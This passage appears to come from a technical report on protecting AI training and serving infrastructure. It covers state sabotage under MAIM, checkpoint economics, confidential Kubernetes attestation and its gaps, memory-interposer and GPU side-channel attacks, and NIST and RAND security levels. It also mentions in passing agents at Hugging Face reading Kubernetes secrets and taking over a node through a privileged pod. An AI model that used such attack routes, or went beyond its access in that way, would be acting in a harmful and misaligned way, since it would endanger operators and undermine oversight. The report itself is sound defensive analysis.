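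Physical buffers have an advantage over staggering jobs because they work regardless of what the jobs do or who controls them. Staggering requires the operator to give one program authority over the timing of all large jobs. An intruder who took over that program could align the jobs instead, without renting any machines or forging an identity.

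## Sabotage by states: what it would take to stop a training run

Attackers linked to Russia have cut power in Ukraine, and some strategists expect states to attack each other's AI projects too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country seeking to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could keep the peace. Their argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy. Interrupting a training run is easy, since ordinary hardware faults do it every few hours, but stopping one for months is much harder.

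### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

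If the leading country kept control of such a system, it might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control, the system could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a rival great power would disable the project before either could happen, and that a country that knew this would have a reason not to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

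Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to strike back after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before a rival's AI project succeeds. In reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions: spying on developers, covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by burying its data centres, because construction would take three to five times as long, total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars, and the data centres would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

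*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries agree not to fortify their largest data centres, so that rivals can still sabotage them. It also calls for AI companies to protect model weights from terrorists and small hostile states. These aims conflict when the sabotage is a cyberattack, the paper's preferred method. An intruder with enough access to alter a model's checkpoints can often copy them too, so an operator can't easily leave a cluster vulnerable to a rival's sabotage while protecting its weights from theft.

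### Why critics doubt the threat

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable. They draw partly on *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, an essay by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND.

One problem is that AI training may be harder to detect than incoming missiles, because a rival might hide it underground or spread it over many sites. Even a project run in the open may reveal little about what its models can do. Rehman and his co-authors worry that a country with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility.

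The largest sites are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites an estimate that Project Rainier, a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts. But a satellite image can't show whether such a site is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could find out, but only if the host country let them in.

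Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence doesn't need exact ones. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the US power grid.

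This example also counts against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat protects American power plants, it may protect American data centres as well. Wildeford and Delaney make this argument from the same policy, noting that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start seeing sabotage as self-defence as they come to understand the danger. That could happen, but a red line at recursion would still be hard to enforce, because a company can hand its research over to AI gradually.

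Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with another critic, David Abecassis, about how much time rivals would have to react. Abecassis thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond, while they say most projections give it months to years. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both figures are forecasts.

A threatened country could also disperse or fortify its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money away from research and would reveal hostile intentions. Dispersal is indeed expensive for synchronous training, because distant GPUs would have to combine their gradients at every step. But a country may have innocent reasons to protect its data centres, so a rival could not infer from such plans that it was seeking dominance. After Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the United Arab Emirates began revising its plans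 for a 5-gigawatt AI project, according to six people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* lists dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities among the options.

The critics' most damaging objection concerns recovery. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Rehman and his co-authors add that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose success is worth *V* to the country, sabotage works with probability *s*, and a sabotaged project costs the country an extra *P* compared with stopping voluntarily. Continuing is then the better choice whenever

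(1 − *s*)*V* > *sP*.

If *P* is zero, the country should continue unless sabotage is certain to work. If *P* is a tenth of *V*, sabotage has to work more than 91% of the time to deter it. If *P* equals *V*, sabotage has to work more than 50% of the time. The objection is therefore strongest when success is worth far more than the money wasted on a failed attempt, and a premise of MAIM is that superintelligence is that valuable.

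Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Limited attacks would show that other countries were serious, force the rival to spend money on defence and steer it towards less dangerous methods. They hope to postpone superintelligence for some years while countries set up inspections. Their argument is easier to defend than the claim that sabotage will stop a project, but it still depends on attacks causing long delays.

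RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Operators following this advice would strengthen the systems that MAIM would leave exposed.

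### What an interruption costs

Checkpoints limit the damage from a brief interruption. If operators save one every *T* minutes and a failure comes at a random moment, the job loses between zero and *T* minutes of work, or *T*/2 on average. With a restart time of *R*, the average cost is

*T*/2 + *R*.

Saving more often reduces this cost, but each save may pause training for a time *C*. If interruptions come every *M* minutes on average, the share of time lost to saving, repeated work and restarts is approximately

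*C*/*T* + (*T*/2 + *R*)/*M*,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*).

As a baseline, Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every 186 minutes. Suppose that each save paused training for one minute and each restart took ten (illustrative values, not Meta's). Saving a checkpoint about every 19 minutes would minimize lost time, and an average interruption would lose about 20 minutes to repeated work and the restart. Including the pauses for saves, the job would lose about 16% of its time.

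If an attacker then doubled the rate of interruptions, and the operators adjusted their checkpoints to match, the loss would rise to about 25% and the same training would take 61 days instead of 54. The attacker would thus have to cause an extra interruption every three hours for two months to delay the model by a week. Striking just before each save would destroy more work, but each interruption would still set the job back by less than half an hour, including the restart. To prevent all progress, the attacker would have to interrupt the job at least every half hour, before it could restart and save again, and the operators would notice that within a day.

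Larger clusters fail more often. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes and would lose more than half its time to pauses and restarts of the assumed length. Its owners would need much faster recovery just to cope with ordinary faults, and this would also protect them against brief attacks.

Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint roughly every two and a quarter hours, so an interruption would have set training back 68 minutes on average, plus the time to restart. The restart can cause a longer delay than the lost work. If it had repeated the cluster's original eight-hour data loading, the total delay would have been over nine hours. With the loading fault repaired, it would have been about an hour and a quarter.

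### Damage that a restart does not repair

These calculations assume that the operators have a working control plane, an intact checkpoint and enough healthy machines, and that they know something is wrong. If an attack makes any of these assumptions false, the delay can be much longer. The delays in the table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What the attack affects | What recovery requires | Likely delay | When operators notice |
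|---|---|---|---|
| One server, or power for a moment | A spare server and the last checkpoint | Minutes to hours | At once |
| Management systems | A rebuilt control plane and new credentials | Days to weeks | At once if the systems stop, perhaps late if an intruder only uses them |
| Checkpoints and backups | An older copy or a fresh start | Up to the length of the run so far | Sometimes only when they try to restore one |
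| Power, cooling or computing equipment | Repairs and replacement parts | Months | Usually at once |
| The model, through hidden corruption | A copy from before the corruption | All the work since then, plus an investigation | Late or never |

An accidental fault in AWS's control plane lasted more than 14 hours in October 2025. An attack might leave undamaged GPUs idle for much longer while operators replace credentials and reinstall machines.

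An intruder with control-plane rights may also be able to delete checkpoints. If that happened on day 40 with no other copies, the project would lose all 40 days of training. Operators can prevent such a loss by sending a daily copy to a separate site, under credentials that aren't stored on the cluster and with a rule against early deletion. An attack would then destroy at most a day's work, or half a day's on average. The copying takes little time over a fast link.

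Saving checkpoints often doesn't help against hidden corruption, because every checkpoint saved after the corruption begins includes the damage. If operators save every 20 minutes and keep only the last ten checkpoints, corruption that goes unnoticed for three hours and 20 minutes will be in all of them. Operators need to keep some older checkpoints from throughout the run and test the model regularly, so that they can tell when it began to go wrong.

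Hendrycks and colleagues consider hidden sabotage attractive because training is unpredictable anyway, which makes an attack hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. But this ambiguity also makes sabotage a poor warning, because a country whose model disappoints may blame its own engineers and try again without learning that a rival objected. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage can deter a country even if nobody can tell who is responsible. That is plausible for a general fear of sabotage, but their plan also uses limited attacks to signal growing concern. Such an attack works as a signal only if the victim recognises it, and a victim that recognises it can look for a clean copy and start repairs.

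### The claim about a $20,000 attack

The case for MAIM is strongest for attacks that damage equipment, because a checkpoint cannot replace hardware. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a Time article by Perrigo, describes a report by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. According to the report, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Time saw a version with the details redacted.

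Gladstone's two researchers spent a year on the report. They visited a data centre run by a large American technology company, together with former members of US special forces, and interviewed officials and operators. They heard about an attempted attack on one component of another data centre. If it had succeeded, it would have shut the whole site for months. They did not name the site or the component, so outsiders can't check this account.

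The length of the shutdown is more believable than the price. According to the report, many important parts come mostly or only from China, and some have waiting lists of several years. An operator without a spare might therefore wait months for one part while all its GPUs still worked. The report also warns that China could delay deliveries on purpose. The power-modulation studies, by contrast, have not shown that a tenant can cause such lasting damage.

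The $20,000 could be the cost of one attempt, and the published account gives no probability of success. If one attempt in 50 worked, a success would cost $1 million on average, which is still very little for a state. The exact price therefore matters much less than whether a single part can stop the whole site and whether an attacker can get to it. Operators can investigate this without knowing the redacted details by listing every part whose failure would shut down the site and whose replacement would take months. They can then buy spares or redesign the site to run without the part.

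Even if the claim is true, it concerns one data centre. A year's shutdown would be a heavy loss for the owner, but a company with other clusters could move the training job to one of them if it had a checkpoint stored elsewhere. A government determined to continue could also let the project use computers that had been serving customers. To stop the project for a year, the saboteurs would have to disable most of the clusters that could take over, and they might have to do so before anyone had time to protect the rest.

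### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's strikes in March 2026 are the clearest evidence so far of what physical attacks can do to cloud data centres. After the United States and Israel attacked it, Iran struck targets in several Gulf states, including AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

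Drones hit two facilities in the Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places. At the first site, the fire department shut down the backup generators along with the main supply.

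The zones in an AWS region are within 100 kilometres of each other. They are far enough apart to protect against a fire or local power failure, but not against a state that can strike several buildings. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Customers who had planned for one zone to take over from another lost service. TeleGeography describes massive outages, while AP calls the disruption localized and limited. Both descriptions fit, because the damage was severe within the region but, unlike some software faults, did not spread to AWS's other regions.

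AWS at first greatly underestimated the repairs:

- On the first day, it expected to reconnect the burning zone within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day, as 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported.
- By 3 March, it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).
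- After further strikes, the last reported in early April, it expected repairs to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.
- On 15 September, it announced that it could not recover data held only in that first zone or only in Bahrain, as described in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

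More than six months after the first strike, AWS was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates and had no date for reopening Bahrain. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Other regions took over much of the work, mostly because customers moved it there. AWS began advising them to leave after the first Bahrain zone failed in March. Most had done so by April, when damage to a second zone took the whole region offline, according to Reuters. Those customers restored backups or copied data they could still reach. If both zones had failed on the same day, customers without a copy elsewhere would have had no time to make one.

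A training project could preserve its work by keeping a copy of the checkpoint in another country, but to resume there it would also need thousands of free accelerators on one fast network. The head of a company that works with AWS told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. Customers who moved a website or database from Bahrain needed much less equipment, and of a more common kind.

The strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a state can disable large data centres and that normal security does little to prevent it. The guards, fences and cameras at AWS's sites are meant to keep out intruders, as AP points out, and can't stop a drone. But the strikes are weak evidence that such attacks would deter an AI project. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the reports do not identify the damaged sites as training clusters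 for advanced models. According to Help Net Security, Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, but did not carry out the threat. The Emirates responded to the war by looking for safer ways to build data centres, the reaction MAIM's critics predicted.

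## Confidential Kubernetes: running work under a control plane that is not trusted

Most of the defences described so far aim to keep intruders out of the control plane. Confidential computing assumes that an intruder may already control it, and uses hardware to hide models and data from them. In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) apply this idea to Kubernetes. Their company, Confidential.ai, designed C8s to protect model weights, training data and users' prompts even when a cloud provider runs the control plane.

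### How a machine proves what it is running

Anyone who controls a server's hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines, can normally read everything in those machines' memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

Encryption alone would not stop a hostile operator from starting a different program in the protected machine and giving it the data. The data's owner therefore needs proof of what is running before handing over a decryption key. Attestation supplies it:

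1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. This is the measurement.
2. Software inside the machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in encrypted memory.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and a hash of the public key. Certificates link the processor's signing key to its manufacturer.
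4. A key service verifies the signature, looks up the measurement in a list of approved ones, and checks that the firmware is recent enough. It also checks that the report contains a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the machine's public key, so only that machine can read it.

If the report did not include the public key, an intruder could copy a genuine report and present it with their own key.

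A model's weights spend most of their time in GPU memory, so the GPU needs protection too. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU produces its own attestation report. Asad and colleagues write that this mode also encrypts GPU memory on the H100 and later models. But according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 protects neither its memory nor the direct links between GPUs, and NVIDIA added encryption for both in the next generation, Blackwell.

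### One model-serving pod in C8s

Suppose a company wants to serve its model on somebody else's cluster. It encrypts the weights before uploading them and keeps the key in its own deposit service. The control plane chooses a server and asks it to start the pod. By default, C8s gives each pod its own confidential virtual machine, with either a whole GPU or a whole hardware partition of a GPU. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine boots.

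That measurement does not cover the container image, because the pod downloads the image after it starts. C8s can still restrict which images run by including the customer's public signing key in the measured configuration. An agent inside the virtual machine then refuses any image that the customer has not signed. Anyone who recognises the measurement therefore knows that the pod can run only images the customer has signed.

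The pod then sends its report to C8s's Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), which also runs in confidential virtual machines. The CDS carries out the checks in step 4 and issues a certificate that lasts for hours. Pods encrypt their traffic to each other and refuse connections from anyone without such a certificate. A pod has to pass the checks again to renew its certificate, so if the operator withdraws approval, the pod loses its connections when the certificate expires.

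When the pod requests the key to the weights, the CDS confirms that the virtual machine and the image are approved and that they may receive this key. It then forwards the request to the owner's deposit service, which verifies the report independently and returns the key encrypted for the pod, so the CDS can't read it. If the owner's key-management system can't encrypt a key for a particular pod, the CDS instead passes the unencrypted key through its own protected memory, where an intruder who had taken over the CDS could copy it.

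The pod can now fetch the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypt them in its own memory and load them onto the GPU. Users' requests arrive through a router in another confidential virtual machine. The user's software verifies the router's attestation before sending anything, and the prompt is readable only inside the router and the pod.

### What a hostile control plane can still do

Asad and colleagues say that a hostile control plane can only deny service, by refusing to start pods, stopping them or disrupting their connections. It can't read the pods' memory, because it lacks the encryption keys, or run a spying program beside the model, because that program's image would not be on the approved list. A machine it adds to the cluster can't produce a valid report, so the CDS will not give that machine a certificate. The key to the weights never enters Kubernetes' own store of secrets,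 which the agents at Hugging Face were able to read.

A hostile control plane could destroy the CDS's signing key by stopping all running copies of the CDS at once, because the key is kept only in their memory. The operator would then have to install and verify a new CDS. Pods could keep communicating in the meantime, but only until their certificates expired a few hours later.

Asad and colleagues support the claim that a control plane can do nothing worse only by argument, and they leave at least two routes unexamined. Kubernetes lets administrators run commands inside a running container, and it sets each container's start command and environment variables. An image's hash doesn't cover these commands or settings. A hostile control plane might therefore misuse an approved image by starting it with different settings or by opening a command line in the running container. The paper describes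 no rule against either.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competing design that deals with both. The signed report contains a hash of the pod's full specification, including its commands and environment variables. The modified kubelet also refuses remote commands, log access and port forwarding unless the workload's owner has allowed them. This design does not yet support GPUs, but C8s could adopt the same checks.

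C8s can also protect a whole node as one confidential virtual machine, which lets several pods share a GPU. Those pods also share a kernel, so a container escape such as CVE-2025-23266 could expose one pod's memory to another. Asad and colleagues advise operators who do this to give each tenant its own nodes.

### What the owner still has to trust

The owner of a model on C8s no longer has to trust the control plane, the hypervisor, the network or the storage, but still has to trust:

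- the makers of the processors and GPUs, including their firmware and signing keys;
- the company that houses the servers, which must keep anyone from tampering with them physically;
- the software inside the confidential virtual machines;
- the CDS, because an intruder who controlled it could issue certificates to impostors;
- whoever approves the list of permitted software.

In a public cloud, the company that houses the servers usually runs the hypervisor as well. C8s trusts that company to house the servers but not to run the hypervisor. This makes sense if the attacker is a dishonest administrator or a remote intruder, but much less if the whole company is hostile.

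The list of permitted software is a weak point because the cluster's operator signs it, although the design otherwise treats operators as untrusted. A dishonest operator could approve a program that copies out users' data. Clients can read the current and previous lists from the CDS, but a complete history, which would expose a brief change, is only planned. A model owner with a deposit service is better protected, because it can refuse to release the key.

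Attestation also doesn't show whether approved software is safe. Hugging Face's dataset loader would have passed every check because it was the company's own program, and the agents could still have exploited its flaws to read whatever the pod could read. C8s would have made their next steps harder, but the CDS isn't meant for long-lived operational credentials like the ones they found. Asad and colleagues recommend keeping those in a separate secrets manager behind an attested proxy, but a compromised pod could still request anything it was entitled to from that proxy.

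### What has been measured

Confidential.ai already uses two of C8s's image checks for a small number of workloads, but the paper reports no security tests or performance measurements. It estimates that each pod's virtual machine needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory. Yang and colleagues measured about 2 gigabytes for Confidential Containers, an established project that also gives each pod its own virtual machine. Pods took 8.9 seconds to start in Confidential Containers and 6.3 seconds in Yang and colleagues' own system, which puts many pods in one virtual machine. Their system produced a signed report in 24 milliseconds. This overhead matters for a cluster with thousands of small pods, but very little for a model that occupies a whole GPU for days.

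The performance overhead of protecting the GPU matters more for AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they report the unfavourable results too.

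| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% less output |
| Serving on one GPU, modified software | Usually under 1% less, at worst 6.5% |
| Serving a large model on eight GPUs, long answers (2,048 tokens) | About 3% less output |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers (256 tokens) | About 14% less output |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps take 11–13% longer |
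| Training on eight GPUs with lower-precision numbers (FP8) | Steps take 24% longer |

The GPUs calculate almost as fast as before. Most of the delay comes from passing commands and data over encrypted links. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and in one test the serving software sent about 185 commands for every step. That adds up to

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds,

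close to the 2.3 milliseconds that Asad and Grunseid measured, on a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of commands and sending them as one. In a test program, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Encrypting the links between GPUs slows communication in a way that software can't fix, and this affects training most. Asad and Grunseid estimate that collective operations lose about 10% of their speed, but they measured a larger loss for all-reduce, which fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, or 16%.

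None of these figures covers training on more than one server. In confidential mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with the network card, so the data must pass through the processor's memory over an encrypted path. That path carried about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, while the InfiniBand ports in Lablup's cluster can carry 50. A large synchronous job could therefore slow down much more than the table suggests. An emerging standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and network card exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it.

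### Attacks through the memory modules

Three attacks published in 2025 broke confidential computing with an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between the processor and a memory module. All three need physical access to a server.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, intercepts traffic to DDR4, an older type of memory. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* reports that WireTap broke Intel's SGX, which C8s does not use. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also works on DDR4 and broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a module that costs less than 50 euros. The module behaves normally at first but later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025).

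TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Using equipment that costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), it extracted keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack works because both companies' memory encryption is deterministic. The same data in the same place always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Some of the extracted keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines. With these, the researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without that protection.

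SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. This is consistent with their technology's stated limits. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks from its threat model. C8s also excludes them, by trusting the company that houses the servers.

A stolen attestation key weakens that exclusion. It lets a thief forge a report that a server is running approved software, whatever it is really running, much as Microsoft's stolen signing key let intruders forge logins. The thief could get such a key by buying a server of the same type and extracting its key, without touching the victim's servers. The checks that Asad and colleagues describe establish that a report comes from a genuine processor, but not where that processor is. An intruder in the control plane who also had such a key might therefore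 add a fake node and receive the key that decrypts the weights. An operator could prevent this by accepting reports only from processors it has registered. The thief would then need a key from one of the cluster's own machines.

For some processors, an attacker may not need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper whose title describes a software-only way to extract the seed of a chip's attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older AMD generation. If the result holds, a key service should stop accepting attestation reports from those chips. GPU protection is newer and has had less scrutiny. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that combining processor and GPU protection gives attackers more targets, and that they can also try to reach the GPU's settings through the server's BMC.

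### Leaks between tenants who share a GPU

Research on ordinary GPU sharing tests a different boundary from these attacks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) isolates tenants from each other by dividing one GPU into hardware partitions, whereas confidential computing protects all tenants' workloads from the operator.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that MIG partitions leak information on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm processor with a Hopper GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory, and a driver moves busy regions to the GPU's own memory. All partitions share the counters and the driver, so one tenant can learn about another's activity by watching whether, and how quickly, its own data moves. The attack needs no administrator rights or physical access.

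The researchers could identify which language model a neighbour was running with about 90% accuracy or better. When they trained the method on one cloud's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy for 20 models fell to 72%. In a test with 20 prompts handled one at a time, they also estimated the number of tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They did not recover any weights or the text of prompts.

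Two cooperating programs in different partitions could also secretly exchange about 8,500 bits a second. That is enough to leak a key but not a model's weights, as with the GPU power signals in *Bit2Watt*.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained, which is fair for the results so far, and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require tenants to share NVLink. They recommend separate counters and better driver isolation for each partition.

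PAGE404 does not break C8s, which needs an AMD or Intel processor. But it suggests caution about pods that share a GPU inside one confidential node, because encrypting memory doesn't hide how long operations take. C8s excludes such side channels from its security guarantees. Tenants can avoid them by renting whole GPUs.

### How much each attacker loses

Confidential computing helps most against theft. If the design also blocks commands and altered settings from the control plane, a remote intruder with full control of Kubernetes would find encrypted weights in storage and encrypted memory on the servers. To read the weights, the intruder would have to find a flaw in the approved software, obtain an attestation key or get a malicious program approved. Each of these is harder than reading a Kubernetes secret. Someone who can only use the model may still copy some of its abilities by sending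 it many questions, which encryption does not prevent.

Silent corruption also becomes harder, because the intruder can't change the program or its memory unnoticed. But the pod will still train on poisoned data if the owner supplies it, and encrypted storage could return an old checkpoint instead of the latest one unless the training software checks for this. Finding the cause of a bad result may also take longer, because NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

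C8s offers little protection against hijacking. It keeps a cryptocurrency miner out of the protected machines, but an intruder in the control plane can stop the owner's pods and run the miner on ordinary machines, which include the underlying nodes in the default arrangement. C8s doesn't require a miner to pass attestation if it doesn't need the owner's data.

Confidential computing does not protect against disruption. An intruder who wants to stop a training run can shut down the pods without reading its memory. C8s also gives such an intruder another target, the CDS. The owner still needs a checkpoint at another site and a way to decrypt it there if the original cluster never comes back.

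## Designs for data centres that must withstand capable attackers

Confidential computing can hide a model from an intruder in the control plane, but it doesn't protect the building or keep the service running. Some recent designs cover the whole data centre. The most modest is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that adapts the security practice of supercomputing centres. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, wants AI companies to be able to resist attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. RAND proposes a facility that would resist the same states but run only finished models.

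### NIST's draft: four zones from supercomputing

The draft, SP 800-239, appeared in July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones:

- The access zone is where users and administrators log in and where outside requests and data arrive.
- The management zone runs the scheduler, the identity service and the monitoring tools, and connects to the BMCs.
- The computing zone contains the accelerators and the fast networks between them.
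- The data storage zone holds training data and models.

NIST had already described the same four zones for supercomputers, and the new draft explains how AI data centres differ. Their access zone is more exposed because, besides handling logins, it may have to answer prompts from the public and exchange datasets and models with other organisations.

Guo and Tomlinson consider tampering with firmware, the low-level software built into each device, to be among the most serious threats, because the changes can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. They also warn about training across several sites, which companies do when one site lacks enough power or cooling. Microsoft connects such sites with dedicated fibre, and attackers could target the connections. In a shared data centre, users have to trust the operator with their data and model owners have to trust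 it with their weights, while the operator has to run code from both.

The draft recommends logging prompts together with the model's answers, so that operators can detect attempts to copy a model by querying it. It also recommends "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network, and hardware that verifies firmware before it runs. A person should approve critical actions such as putting a new model into service. If a node fails during training, operators can use a recovery method that repeats only the part of the training step that the node lost, instead of returning to the last checkpoint.

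None of the draft's six groups of recommendations is devoted to the management network. The draft also doesn't estimate what its recommendations would cost or how much they would slow computing, and it leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, notes that the draft describes security as a shared responsibility but concentrates on what operators should do. NIST accepted comments on this initial version until 25 September 2026. Private companies can choose whether to follow it, and Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for more specific guidelines.

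### A trial on a British supercomputer

In *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) describe what it takes to separate tenants on a supercomputer. They set aside some nodes of Isambard-AI, a British national machine at the University of Bristol, and installed Kubernetes on them. They wanted to let researchers analyse sensitive data, such as medical records, and to host language models for users including the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial shows how hard it can be to separate tenants inside a computing zone, though it did not test NIST's draft.

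Kubernetes can block traffic between tenants only if it passes through the operating system. Isambard-AI's fast network bypasses the operating system to save time, so containers on the same node would normally share the node's network cards without isolation. Watson and colleagues gave each job a numbered label. The network card adds the label to everything the job sends, and the switches deliver that traffic only to recipients with the same label. A modified driver ties the label to the container's network identity, which a program inside the container can't change.

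In tests by Watson and colleagues, two containers with the same label could communicate until the testers changed one of the labels. A third container could not listen in, even when the testers gave it the label and service number of one of the others. These results are encouraging, but Watson and colleagues call the work only a preliminary penetration test.

The labels caused no meaningful delay. Running under Kubernetes raised the time for a small message from 2.22 to 3.11 microseconds, but large transfers still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second. At that speed, a 100-megabyte transfer takes 4 milliseconds, so the extra 0.89 microseconds adds about 0.02%.

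The greater drawback is complexity, because the isolation depends on several separate programs, many of which the team had to modify. One of them, originally developed for agricultural devices, has had no activity for more than a year and is unlikely to receive security fixes. Each network card can support only three isolated pods. Finished jobs also kept their labels, so the supply would eventually have run out if the team had not set old jobs to be deleted automatically.

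Jobs that use the fast network have to run in a part of the cluster that allows privileged pods, which is the worst weakness. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the isolation. The agents at Hugging Face used a privileged pod to take over a node. Bristol does not yet offer the system as a regular service, and Slurm will continue to schedule the largest jobs.

### Five levels of attacker

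NIST's draft recommends measures without specifying which attackers they should stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* started with the attacker and defined five security levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
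| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

Even the definition of SL5 is cautious. It requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim such protection.

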